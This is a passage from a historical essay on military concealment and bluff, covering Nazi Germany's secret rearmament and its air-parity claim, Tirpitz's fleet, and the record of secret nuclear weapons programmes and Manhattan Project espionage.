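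On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler spoke to the army's commanders for about two and a half hours. According to stol.it's *Die gesamte politische Macht*, there was no script and nobody was officially allowed to take notes. Three records survive anyway, including one by General Kurt Liebmann. In Liebmann's notes, Hitler says that the most dangerous time will be while Germany is building up its armed forces. That period will show whether France has any statesmen. If it does, France will attack rather than give Germany time, probably with its eastern allies. The notes are condensed, so the phrases shouldn't be taken as Hitler's exact words, but the argument is the same as in his letter two months earlier.

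In the same speech he told the generals that he wanted to conquer "living space" in the east. The party newspaper reported the meeting but not what he said. So he was hiding his strength and also his intentions, which were more alarming.

He also had a rough idea of how long the danger would last. According to the minutes in German History in Documents and Images' *Cabinet Discussion on Budget Priorities*, he told his ministers on 8 February that for the next four or five years the main principle must be "everything for the armed forces". That would have taken Germany to 1937 or 1938.

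Many books quote Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, as telling a private meeting of German journalists in April 1940 that a French prime minister should have marched against Hitler in 1933, but that the French let Germany slip through the danger zone. A more reliable source is *Missed Opportunities* (Goebbels, 1940), an article he published under his own name, dated 2 June. He wrote that the right day for Germany's enemies to act would have been 30 January 1933, the day Hitler took office, "or 31 January at the latest". They had a second chance, which he called "more difficult", when Germany left the League of Nations that October. They then did nothing about conscription or the occupation of the Rhineland.

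Goebbels was writing propaganda while France was collapsing, and he wanted Hitler to look like a genius surrounded by fools. Hitler's secret speech to his commanders in February 1939, *Geheimrede Hitlers vor den Truppenkommandanten*, has a similar weakness, since he presented everything since 1933 as the steady execution of one plan. The statements from 1932 and 1933 are better evidence, because Hitler did not yet know that France would hold back. Goebbels also gave concealment no credit. He thought Germany's enemies knew what the Nazis wanted and deluded themselves about it.

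### What secret work could produce

Germany gained useful knowledge from its secret work. Fewer than 1,000 Germans took part in the training in the Soviet Union, but the whole officer corps numbered only 4,000. Johnson counts more than 40 future generals who visited, studied, trained or taught there, including Heinz Guderian and Erich von Manstein. In 1933 hardly any other German officers had practical experience of tanks or modern aircraft, so these men greatly influenced how the much larger force that followed was trained.

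The army also learned at the bases which weapons not to buy. Tests at the gas sites convinced its leaders that chemical weapons would not work well with the fast, mobile warfare they were planning. To some extent, the treaty even helped Germany. Building a few prototypes was cheap, and War on the Rocks argues that Germany kept pace with other countries' technology at a fraction of the cost because it didn't have to buy large numbers of weapons that would soon be out of date.

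The same article's claim that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the Soviet bases seems too strong. The article traces Germany's main wartime tanks to designs that engineers tested at Kazan, but the Messerschmitt 109, the fighter with which Germany began the war, dates from after Lipetsk closed in 1933. German engineers could have done much of the earlier work at home once Hitler stopped worrying about the treaty, though they would have started several years later. That delay mattered a great deal because Germany expected four or five dangerous years.

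Germany could not build a large army in secret. By 1932 the army had plans to expand quickly to 21 divisions, but it had no pool of trained reservists to fill them, because the men it had trained were still serving their twelve-year terms. It also lacked the weapons, since the factories in the Soviet Union had mostly failed. A few hundred pilots could pass as civilians, but hundreds of thousands of recruits would be hard to hide, because they would need barracks, uniforms and instructors, and their families would know where they were.

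Johnson writes that Hitler tripled the size of the army within two years of taking power. Growth on that scale was bound to become obvious, whatever the budget showed. The earlier secret work shortened the period when France was most likely to attack, between the first visible sign of a mass army and the point at which that army could fight.

### Why Hitler announced it in March 1935

Time's *Hitler to the Powers* reported that early in 1935 Britain and France offered to accept Germany's existing level of rearmament, even though it violated the Treaty of Versailles, as part of a wider settlement. Under the settlement, Germany would join a pact against air attack and other pacts to protect its eastern neighbours and Austria. British ministers planned to visit Berlin in March to discuss the offer.

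On 4 March the British government published a white paper that criticised German rearmament. Hitler put off the visit, saying he had a cold. A few days later Germany revealed that it had an air force, the Luftwaffe. On 16 March, the day after France moved to lengthen its military service, Hitler announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten.

The white paper and the French law gave Hitler pretexts for announcing rearmament, but he probably had several reasons. One was that the army could not reach 36 divisions without conscription, and no government can call up a whole age group in secret. Germany might have hidden the air force a little longer, but it too needed so many recruits and bases that civilian flying clubs could no longer serve as cover.

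The offer from Britain and France had also made secrecy less valuable, because it showed Hitler that they already knew a good deal about his rearmament and would rather bargain over it than fight. He could have accepted the offer and kept what he had. Instead, he announced a much larger army on his own authority, which avoided the offer's conditions but risked that they would respond with force. He may have judged from the offer that this risk was small.

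Announcing the air force also allowed Hitler to frighten people with it. Themistocles had likewise gone from hiding to revealing when he told the Spartans about the wall, but he waited until it was high enough to defend. Hitler announced his air force when some of its fighters still lacked suitable weapons, and the air ministry in Berlin doesn't seem to have been ready for the publicity. He was barely two years into the four or five that he had told his cabinet to expect. He had written to Reichenau that he planned to seek recognition from other countries only after Germany had finished rearming and organised its economy for defence.

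Germany remained vulnerable after the announcement, since a determined opponent could still have stopped it. From then on it relied on bluff, especially by exaggerating the strength of its air force.

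## What Britain and France knew, and why they did not act

The British and French governments knew that Germany was rearming years before Hitler announced it. Allied inspectors told them so in 1927, a few weeks after a former German head of government had told the German parliament about the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. By late 1934 the British had a nearly correct count of Germany's military aircraft. They misjudged how fast the air force would grow and what Hitler wanted it for, and they had several reasons not to use force. After 1935 Germany exaggerated its air power, and British estimates swung from too low to too high.

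### The exposure of December 1926

The Manchester Guardian exposed the German army's Soviet ventures. On 9 December 1926 the Social Democratic paper *Vorwärts* printed the revelations under the headline "Soviet Grenades for German Guns", according to Far Outliers (2024), a history blog. Dockers in the port of Stettin told the Social Democrats that they had seen freighters bringing in Russian shells for the army and had received extra money to keep quiet.

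A week later Philipp Scheidemann, who had led the republic's first government in 1919, repeated the charges in the Reichstag, where parliamentary immunity protected him from prosecution. He named four ships that had carried shells from Leningrad to Stettin that autumn and said officers had gone to Russia on false passports, according to *Crisis in Reichstag*, a press report of the debate. He also accused the army's leaders of evading the limit of 100,000 men, according to The Weimar Republic's *December 1926*, an online chronology. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer. The next day the Reichstag passed a vote of no confidence and the government resigned, as the Hawera Star, a small New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Secret Arming* (1926). By January another small New Zealand newspaper, The Guardian and Evening Star, had discussed the story in an editorial, *German Disarmament*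 (1927).

The Allies did nothing about it. On 12 December, between the newspaper reports and the speech, they had agreed to withdraw the control commission at the end of January, and they kept to that date. Two days before the agreement, the German and French foreign ministers, Stresemann and Briand, had received the Nobel Peace Prize for improving relations between their countries. Neither man had much reason to reopen the question of German disarmament.

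In its final report, the commission said that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to obstruct the inspectors. The report had little effect in London or Paris. The explanation that the inspectors had no conclusive proof of deceit isn't very convincing, because a German politician had just given parliament the names of the ships.

The bases stayed open until 1933, although some observers had thought that publicity alone would end the secret arming. *German Political Crisis*, a report sent from London on 20 December, said it was "generally recognised" that such arming must now fail. Work on the tank school at Kama began the following year. *Germany and Soviet* reported that in October 1928 another Socialist deputy gave *Vorwärts* the code names from the early negotiations with the Soviets, such as "cases" for aeroplanes and "the firm N.N." for the Junkers works.

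### Counting aircraft

After Hitler came to power, Germany replaced the Soviet Union as the main target of British intelligence. *British Intelligence on the German Air Force and Aircraft Industry, 1933–1939* (Wark, 1982) explains that the air force received the most attention because Germany could threaten Britain directly only with bombers. The British air staff feared a "knock-out blow", a massive air attack that would break civilian morale and force a quick surrender.

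Some Germans hardly tried to keep the air force secret. In June 1933 a German air ministry official told the British air attaché that it was useless to hide that Germany was arming in the air. The official later took this back, and the attaché suspected that the German government had arranged the conversation to test Britain's reaction. On another occasion the attaché pointed to some new mail planes, and the wife of a German aviation official replied that she supposed they were two of the new single-seat fighters. Both stories come from Purves's *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (1966).

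At the beginning of 1933 the British Air Ministry thought Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use. A Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934 put the total at 338, including 62 still under construction. On 28 November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, the leading Conservative in the government, told Parliament that the true figure probably lay between 600 and a higher estimate. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter in an official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), puts the actual number of aircraft of operational types in December at no more than 584.

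Estimates from outside the government were usually less accurate, particularly for the number of civilian aircraft Germany could convert for war. The Air Ministry put this number at about 250 in early 1934. Captain Guest, a member of Parliament, said 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers put it at roughly 2,400, more than all the licensed civilian aircraft the Air Ministry believed Germany had.

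The French were at least as well informed. Wark notes that they had the details of Germany's January 1934 programme to produce 3,715 aircraft in two years, a target later raised to 4,021. He thinks this suggests an excellent source in the German air ministry. The source may have been "Agent L", a German informant who gave the French important data on the air force in 1933 and 1934, according to a New York Journal of Books review of the historian R. T. Howard's *Spying on the Reich*.

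The British were better at counting the aircraft Germany had than at predicting how many it would have. In the same speech, Baldwin said that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50 per cent in Europe a year later, as long as Germany did not speed up, but Germany adopted a larger programme in January 1935. Because counting and predicting differed in this way, two conflicting accounts can both be largely right. The standard one, Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy*, describes British agencies as badly underestimating German rearmament at first, which is hard to reconcile with the record above, whereas Purves found both the government and the public well informed. Wark had better evidence, because Purves wrote before most of the government's papers were open.

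German secrecy was therefore most effective at hiding the rate of growth. The British may also have wanted to believe the lower forecasts. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, suggested that British estimates stayed low because higher ones would have required action that officials did not want to take. This is difficult to prove, since an official who lowers an estimate for that reason is unlikely to record the reason.

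### Why they did not use force

France had last tried force in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr with Belgium. German workers refused to cooperate, the franc fell sharply, and Britain did not support the occupation. French troops left in 1925. France promised in the Locarno treaty that year not to invade Germany except in a few situations, which did not include a breach of the disarmament rules. An attack over secret rearmament would have been expensive, and France would probably have had to carry it out without Britain.

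Hauser (2023), in *Disarming Germany*, finds that France pressed hard for disarmament to neutralise the German army, while Britain was more concerned about threats from the sea and air. Historians disagree about whether the Polish leader, Marshal Piłsudski, proposed a preventive war to France in 1933, though writers often say he did. France never launched the attack that Hitler had warned his generals about.

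Meanwhile, all the main British parties and much of the public had come to think the Treaty of Versailles too harsh on Germany. This made it hard for any British government to threaten war to enforce the treaty.

The Depression made rearmament harder to pay for and made Germany look less dangerous. In April 1935 a Manchester Guardian correspondent wrote that Germany might ignore treaties but could not ignore "the laws of economics", and that its rearmament was already slowing down. British and French military staffs knew that German arms factories were not yet working on a war scale. The Mefo bills and secret budgets hid how much the German government was willing to borrow. This probably encouraged observers to underestimate Germany, and so may have helped it more than hiding its aircraft did.

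The British also hoped to limit German arms by agreement, which gave them a reason not to punish Germany for the arms it already had. They had granted Germany equal rights in principle, and they kept pursuing a deal even after it walked out of the Disarmament Conference in October 1933. In June 1935 they signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent as large as their own, and they wanted a similar pact for air forces.

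Goddard (2018), in *When Right Makes Might*, argues that the way Hitler justified his demands was decisive. Until late 1938 he appealed to equality and national self-determination, principles the British shared. These appeals suggested that Germany could live within a revised European order and made it hard for British opponents of appeasement to win support. Secrecy plays almost no part in this explanation. Goddard notes that Cabinet and Foreign Office papers record many debates about German rearmament from at least 1933.

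The British had a good idea of what Hitler wanted first. In 1934 Eric Phipps, the British ambassador in Berlin, listed union with Austria, changes to the eastern border, an outlet to the south or east, and a colony. A government with limited aims might have wanted all of these, so the list did not show whether Hitler would stop there. He had told his generals that he wanted to conquer living space in the east, but in public he talked about equality for Germany.

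Goddard's explanation fits what the British did with their information, but it gives a lot of weight to Hitler's words. The British also had a large air force and a low count of German aircraft, which would have made waiting seem fairly safe whatever he said.

### Were they buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders appeased Hitler mainly to gain time, not because they were naive about him. They define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions that aim to avoid war at least in the short term. A government may make them to satisfy a rival for good, to free itself to face a greater threat, or to gain time to arm and find allies. In Ripsman and Levy's account, British leaders expected to have to fight Germany eventually. By March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region demilitarised by treaty, those leaders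 believed the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour. They expected British rearmament to reverse the shift by the end of the decade, which gave them a reason to wait instead of striking early.

Goddard objects that the British made surprisingly little use of the time. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, and his Cabinet avoided military measures and alliances that they feared would make Germany feel insecure. If Britain had only been waiting until it was stronger, it should also have waited longer before changing course. In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, and within a few months Britain began to prepare for confrontation. Many historians think that its military position was then worse than before, partly because it had lost a useful ally in Czechoslovakia.

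The record of British rearmament contains evidence for both sides. In February 1936 the Cabinet approved a larger air programme, with £50 million for reserves, which suggests it was preparing for war. But until Germany took over Austria in March 1938, the Cabinet would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade. *When states appease* (2015) takes a middle position, arguing that Chamberlain wanted to reduce the risk of German expansion but had strong electoral reasons to spend the money at home.

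The wish to buy time is a poor explanation for British and French inaction before 1935. Germany was weak then but growing quickly, so delay favoured Germany. If British and French leaders had been sure war was coming, they would have done better to confront Hitler before he had a large army. The explanation is much stronger from 1936, but it depends on a British belief that Germany was already ahead. In the air, at least, the British had come to believe this before it was true, partly because of something Hitler told them.

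### The claim of parity

Hitler's cold only delayed the British visit. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden met him in Berlin later in March 1935. Wark cites the British record of the talks, which some accounts say never took place. Hitler told them his air force was already as strong as the RAF and that he was aiming for parity with France.

The claim was false. Germany can't have had more than about 1,000 operational aircraft at the time, while the RAF had at least 3,000, including reserves. But Hitler may not have been lying. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* suggests he more probably compared Germany's total with Britain's first-line strength, the aircraft in its regular squadrons, which Baldwin had given as 880. German officials later played the claim down.

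The British air staff correctly told the Cabinet that the RAF was still considerably stronger than the German air force, but the Cabinet believed Hitler's boast instead. In May, Baldwin told Parliament that he had been "completely wrong" about Germany's future growth and that his only facts came from Hitler himself. German secrecy probably made the boast easier to believe, since Germany published nothing that could have settled the matter.

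The boast was also useful to people who wanted Britain to rearm. According to Purves, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, leaked it to newspapers without the government's permission. He also passed information about German air strength to Winston Churchill, who was out of office and campaigning for a larger air force.

### Displays and guided tours

Germany had claimed to be strong, so it had to look strong. The air force held mass fly-pasts for the public and foreign observers, which included Junkers 52 transports repainted to look like new bombers. The Dornier 17 bomber outpaced several foreign fighters at air shows, but the demonstration aircraft was hand-built, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower.

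Germany also chose experts to carry the message abroad. Charles Lindbergh, the American who had made the first solo flight across the Atlantic, received special permission to tour factories and fly German aircraft. He became convinced that Germany had better designs and could mass-produce them, and he told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. His assessment reportedly influenced Chamberlain at Munich. General Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, made a similar tour in August 1938 and warned that his force would not last more than a couple of weeks in a war.

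These visitors exaggerated a real danger. By September 1939 Germany had 3,609 first-line aircraft, against 1,911 for the RAF at home and overseas. But the British feared a knock-out blow, and German air planners concluded in 1938 that they could not yet deliver one because they lacked the right aircraft and bases close enough to Britain. Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, finds that for most of the decade the British collected details from different departments without combining them into one assessment. That must have made it harder to judge what the German aircraft could do.

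Independent experts also struggled to assess German air strength. *The German Air Force* (1939), an estimate in an aviation journal, said that no other subject had "wilder misstatements" in circulation, and that claims of German superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of Munich. The estimate itself had no reliable information to draw on because Germany treated sending any abroad as treason.

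### Which deception helped Germany more?

Hiding its strength let Germany train men and test designs. It did much less to prevent a military response, because Britain and France knew about the rearmament and had other reasons not to act. The secrecy affected their decisions mainly by obscuring how fast German forces would grow. If the British had known Germany's plans for 1935 and 1936, they might have started expanding their own forces a year or two earlier.

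The bluff probably had a larger effect on what Britain and France did in a crisis. Howard believes that Germany's inflated image made the Munich agreement possible, although he says that Chamberlain and the French leader, Édouard Daladier, needed little convincing. They wanted so badly to avoid a war that they might well have made the same concessions with accurate figures, but they would have had a much weaker argument for doing so.

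Bluffing also hurt Germany, because it gave Britain a reason to arm. After Hitler claimed parity, the Cabinet adopted a plan for 1,512 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937. The air staff, who did not believe him, had proposed a deadline of March 1939. The new plan provided few reserves, so the Cabinet gained less than those dates suggest. Still, rising powers hide their strength to avoid reactions much like this one. Later alarms had a similar effect. British factories produced 158 aircraft in April 1938 and nearly 800 a month by the outbreak of war, as many as German factories.

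Hiding its intentions may have helped Germany more than hiding or exaggerating its strength. According to Goddard, Hitler largely stopped appealing to equality for Germany after Munich and began to justify his demands by German power. By January 1939 Britain had committed itself to a larger bomber force and a substantial army to fight in France. Most historians place the turning point in British policy in March, when Germany occupied Prague. The British still had an exaggerated fear of German bombers in both months. If that fear had been their main reason for not acting, they would probably have remained cautious, but they prepared to fight once they decided that Hitler's aims had no limit.

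## Secret nuclear programmes and the Kaiser's fleet

People remember interwar Germany and China because both became very strong, so the two cases can't show how often hiding works. Germany's earlier attempt to build a battle fleet without provoking Britain mostly failed. Britain did not attack the fleet in peacetime, but it built more ships than Germany and made agreements with France and Russia. There have been enough nuclear weapons programmes to count how often secrecy worked. According to a review of the main study, published by the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2024), ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded.

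### A fleet voted in public

Under laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany began building a battle fleet for the North Sea. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. In an internal memo of February 1900, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), his budget department calculated that the first law gave Germany a battle fleet one third as strong as Britain's and that the second would raise that to two thirds. The department thought Britain would struggle to keep its lead because it had trouble recruiting sailors and many old ships to replace.

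Until the fleet was strong enough to deter Britain, it was a tempting target, and the planners called these years the "danger zone". A low profile would have suited them, but Tirpitz also needed money from the Reichstag, which he won through a public campaign. Epkenhans writes in *German Naval Strategy in World War I and World War II* that officers and professors toured the country giving lectures, the navy staged mock battles in specially built basins, and the Navy League soon had almost a million members.

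The navy was more careful about revealing its aims. In 1899 Tirpitz privately promised the Kaiser that the finished fleet would take away Britain's inclination to attack and let him carry out "a great overseas policy". In public, officials talked more about defence and trade. But they justified the 1900 law in print by arguing that the fleet had to be dangerous even to the greatest naval power, which could only mean Britain, and Epkenhans thinks the Kaiser's speeches removed any remaining doubt.

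Tirpitz did not want to show off the ships, but in 1904 the Kaiser presented all of them to King Edward VII at Kiel. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalls the king exchanging meaningful glances with the head of the British Admiralty. The following February a junior Admiralty minister, Arthur Lee, said the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had been declared. The Kaiser and the Navy League wanted a much larger programme in reply. Tirpitz refused and offered his resignation. He thought extra demands at that moment would probably have brought a direct threat of war.

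Tirpitz was writing after Germany's defeat and wanted to show that his fleet had kept the peace, but the fear of an attack was real at the time. In late 1904 Admiral Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested to the king that Britain seize the German fleet at Kiel. The Admiralty's records contain no plan for this, and Fisher may mainly have wanted the Germans to hear about it. The Kaiser took the rumours seriously enough to have his staffs study occupying Danish territory, which would have helped keep the British out of the Baltic.

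### The scare of 1909

Britain was slow to respond. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), British officials quickly noticed that Germany was building against them, but until well after 1906 they worried more about France and Russia. As with the United States and China after 2001, other enemies probably delayed the response more than concealment did. Britain reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These agreements were a setback for Tirpitz, who, according to the same article, had also hoped that a strong fleet would make Germany an attractive ally for Britain.

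In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships look obsolete, and from then on Britain and Germany compared their fleets by counting dreadnoughts. The German navy normally ordered its ships on a published timetable, so the British could work out its future strength years ahead. In the autumn of 1908 it quietly promised contracts for two ships, the battleship *Oldenburg* and the battle cruiser *Goeben*, several months before the official date of 1 April 1909.

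Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows how quickly the British found out about the early orders. A Berlin newspaper reported them on 13 October, and the British naval attaché confirmed the story and then reported that the yards were collecting material. The Danzig shipyard turned away both the attaché and Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms manufacturer Vickers and spied for the Admiralty. Dawson walked out on the ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made the German navy's guns and much of its armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

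The secret turned out to be minor. Tirpitz told the Reichstag in March that he had promised the contracts early to get a better price, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official date. Neither ship entered service early. But the Admiralty assumed that ships started early would be finished early, and it also overestimated how fast the Germans could build. It knew about their excellent shipyards and gun factories, but not about the navy's cumbersome procurement or the late deliveries of armour plate. The British had previously expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now feared 17, or possibly 21, against 18 British ones, but Germany actually had ten.

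The British already knew that Germany could build more ships. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that the growth of Krupp and the shipyards was "well known" to the Admiralty in the winter of 1907–8, but that it had no sign then that Germany would start ships early (Hansard, 1909). The early contracts seemed to be such a sign. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so his explanation did little to reassure the British, and Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

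Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and eight in 1909. In July, The Spectator (1909) reported that the government had decided to have the second four of the eight ready by March 1912. So Germany got a better price on two ships but faced a much larger British fleet.

By the outbreak of war Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent as many. This was not far below the two thirds Tirpitz had wanted. But he had assumed that Britain would need to keep much of its fleet overseas, and Britain's agreements with France and Russia made it easier to bring ships home. In 1912 Britain also gave up the idea of a decisive battle and chose to rely on a blockade. The German fleet could not break a distant blockade without risking its own destruction.

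Playing down Germany's intentions failed largely because the British could count its ships. Britain depended on food and other goods from overseas, so a strong fleet across the North Sea was dangerous whatever Germany planned to do with it at the time. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote in 1909 that what the Germans could do when the need arose mattered, whatever they said they had done or intended. However, many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany was less central to its policy than the traditional account suggests, so Tirpitz's fleet may explain only part of the British build-up.

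### Four ways to get the bomb

A few nuclear weapons can almost immediately make a state far more dangerous to attack, whereas a navy grows one ship at a time. Secrecy is therefore especially tempting for a state developing nuclear weapons, and preventive attack is especially tempting for its rivals.

The political scientist Vipin Narang has classified how states try to get there. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, and later in the book *Seeking the Bomb*, distinguishes four strategies:

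- Hedging means developing the ability to build a bomb later without committing to one now.
- Sprinting means building one openly, as fast as possible.
- Sheltered pursuit means building one under the protection of a major power that tolerates the programme.
- Hiding means building one in secret, in the hope of presenting others with a finished weapon.

In Narang's theory, how a state pursues nuclear weapons depends on the threats it faces, its alliances, its domestic politics, its vulnerability to outside intervention and whether a superpower will shield it. The Soviet Union, France and China could sprint for the bomb because stopping them would have been very difficult or harmful to whoever tried. States that are easier to attack or sanction, and have no protector, have more reason to hide their programmes.

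These are some of the best-known attempts at hiding:

| State | How outsiders learned of the programme | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The CIA had an informant inside it | The United States made Taiwan shut it down in 1988 |
| Iraq | Inspectors found most of it after the 1991 Gulf War | The inspectors dismantled it |
| Libya | Western intelligence agencies penetrated its supply network, and Western governments stopped a cargo of centrifuge parts in 2003 | Libya gave it up that year |
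| Syria | Israel identified a reactor under construction | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |
| South Africa | A Soviet satellite spotted a test site in 1977 | South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them |

Only one attempt in ten succeeded, but some of the others failed for reasons other than poor concealment. Iraq hid its programme quite well. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly expanded its work on enriching uranium, and the inspectors who arrived ten years later found much more than Western governments had expected. The inspectors were there only because Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. If he had not invaded, Iraq might have become the second success.

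The success rate is also low because the states that choose to hide tend to be the ones others could stop most easily. They might have done even worse in the open.

The count also leaves out states that deceived others while a great power protected them. Narang classes Israel as a sheltered case, but Israel told the United States for years that its reactor at Dimona was for peaceful research, and it kept visiting American scientists away from the underground plant where it separated plutonium. Concealment probably helped Israel, since American presidents could more easily tolerate a bomb that nobody had officially seen. One in ten is therefore the success rate for hiding without a protector, not for nuclear secrecy in general.

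A leader may also accept long odds if failure would do him little harm. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says that leaders often expect to lose the programme but not the regime. His example is Syria's Bashar al-Assad, who he thinks came within weeks of succeeding with a reactor built above ground. That seems to overstate how close Assad was, because a working reactor would still have needed time to produce plutonium. But Assad stayed in power for another seventeen years after losing the reactor, until Syrian rebels overthrew him in 2024 for unrelated reasons.

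### Guessing too high and too low

American intelligence has often misjudged foreign nuclear programmes, and secrecy has not always led it to underestimate them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some states and underestimated that of others. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats and warns that this can lead to rash policy decisions. An article in Good Authority, based on several years of archival research, finds both overblown panics and surprise discoveries since the Second World War.

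The first major American error was to underestimate how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. At the end of the Second World War, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. They tested a bomb in August 1949, and the Americans found out only when one of their aircraft picked up radioactive debris.

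Soviet secrecy was only part of the reason for the surprise. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson explains the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence did well against the German programme because Groves kept the effort under central control, and that this was the main difference from the Soviet case. Groves also believed that the Soviets had too little good uranium ore, and such overconfidence can lead a rival to miss a programme that a state has hidden only moderately well.

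Western governments underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated what was left of it in 2003. The first error probably contributed to the second, because officials who had missed one programme had reason to doubt a search that found nothing.

### The Manhattan Project's secrets

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was hard to keep secret because it employed well over 100,000 people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the project, cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's account that the secrecy was aimed at Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, and American politicians and the public. It failed against the Soviet Union, then an ally of the United States, but largely succeeded against the others.

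Groves worried a lot about Congress, which could cut off his huge budget or investigate him after the war. That may have distracted him from Soviet spies. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared responsibility for catching them. The project also needed the best physicists available and could not be choosy, and a significant number of leading scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. One spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. Another, Ted Hall, was a communist who had graduated from Harvard at 18. He approached the Soviets himself in 1944, when he was 19, and told them that the Soviet Union needed to keep up with the project so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

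Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which mattered because the Soviets feared that the Americans might be feeding them false information. The design was also useful because the Western Allies had cornered most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the ore the Soviets had was better suited to making plutonium than to making a uranium bomb.

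The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved them any time, since Soviet scientists had to check everything laboriously, but he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Holloway also thinks espionage would have helped the Soviets more if their leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

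The American government itself also revealed a good deal. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. Groves hoped that one authorised account would stop the leaks. The report left out the most sensitive technical details, but the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve. According to Gordin, even its omissions were hints about which methods probably would not work.

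### What Flyorov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and reported it in an American journal. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how other physicists had responded. He noticed the Americans' silence and drew conclusions from it.

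Flyorov found no response. American journals had almost stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and the leading people in the field were no longer publishing in them. Physicists in the United States had begun withholding their results in 1940 to keep them from Germany. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

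Flyorov could infer this from a two-year gap in publications only because physicists had previously written so much about fission. The German army risked a similar inference in 1932 when it suddenly classified its officer lists. The American scientists might have given less away by continuing to publish harmless papers under the same famous names, but that would have taken their time and careful coordination.

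Silence also revealed much less than the spies did, because it suggested that a secret programme existed but not how large it was, what methods it used or when it might succeed. Stalin also had warnings other than Flyorov's letter. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports about British work on a bomb since the previous autumn, and historians disagree about how much the letter influenced the decision to start a small programme later in 1942.

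### Programmes nobody found

Any count of secret programmes leaves out those that nobody discovered. This makes it hard to judge whether hiding works, because the best-hidden cases are the most likely to be missing. South Africa might have remained only a suspected case if President F. W. de Klerk had not announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and destroyed them.

The missing cases probably don't change the result much for nuclear weapons. A bomb requires a reactor or an enrichment plant, and most states that build a bomb eventually test it or let others know about it, because a bomb nobody knows about can't deter anyone. If two more states had secretly succeeded, the record would be three successes in twelve attempts, or 25 per cent, and hiding would still usually fail. The missing cases are more likely to be small efforts that a government abandoned early, and adding those would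 lower the success rate.

The problem is much worse for a capability that leaves few traces and is most useful while it stays secret. The British read many German coded messages during the Second World War, and the public did not learn the full story until the 1970s. If the British government had kept the secret permanently, historians would have explained some Allied successes by luck or good generalship. A historical list of clandestine capabilities must therefore overrepresent those that failed to stay hidden, though nobody can say by how much.

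### What helped a programme survive

Several things made South Africa's programme easier to hide. Its first enrichment plant was small, and over about a decade it produced enough uranium for only a handful of bombs. The country mined its own uranium instead of importing it. It also chose a bomb design simple enough to trust without a full nuclear test, so it could continue the programme after abandoning the test site the satellite had found. Iraq, by contrast, bought equipment from many foreign companies, any of which might have revealed the programme, and Libya depended on a smuggling network that Western intelligence had penetrated.

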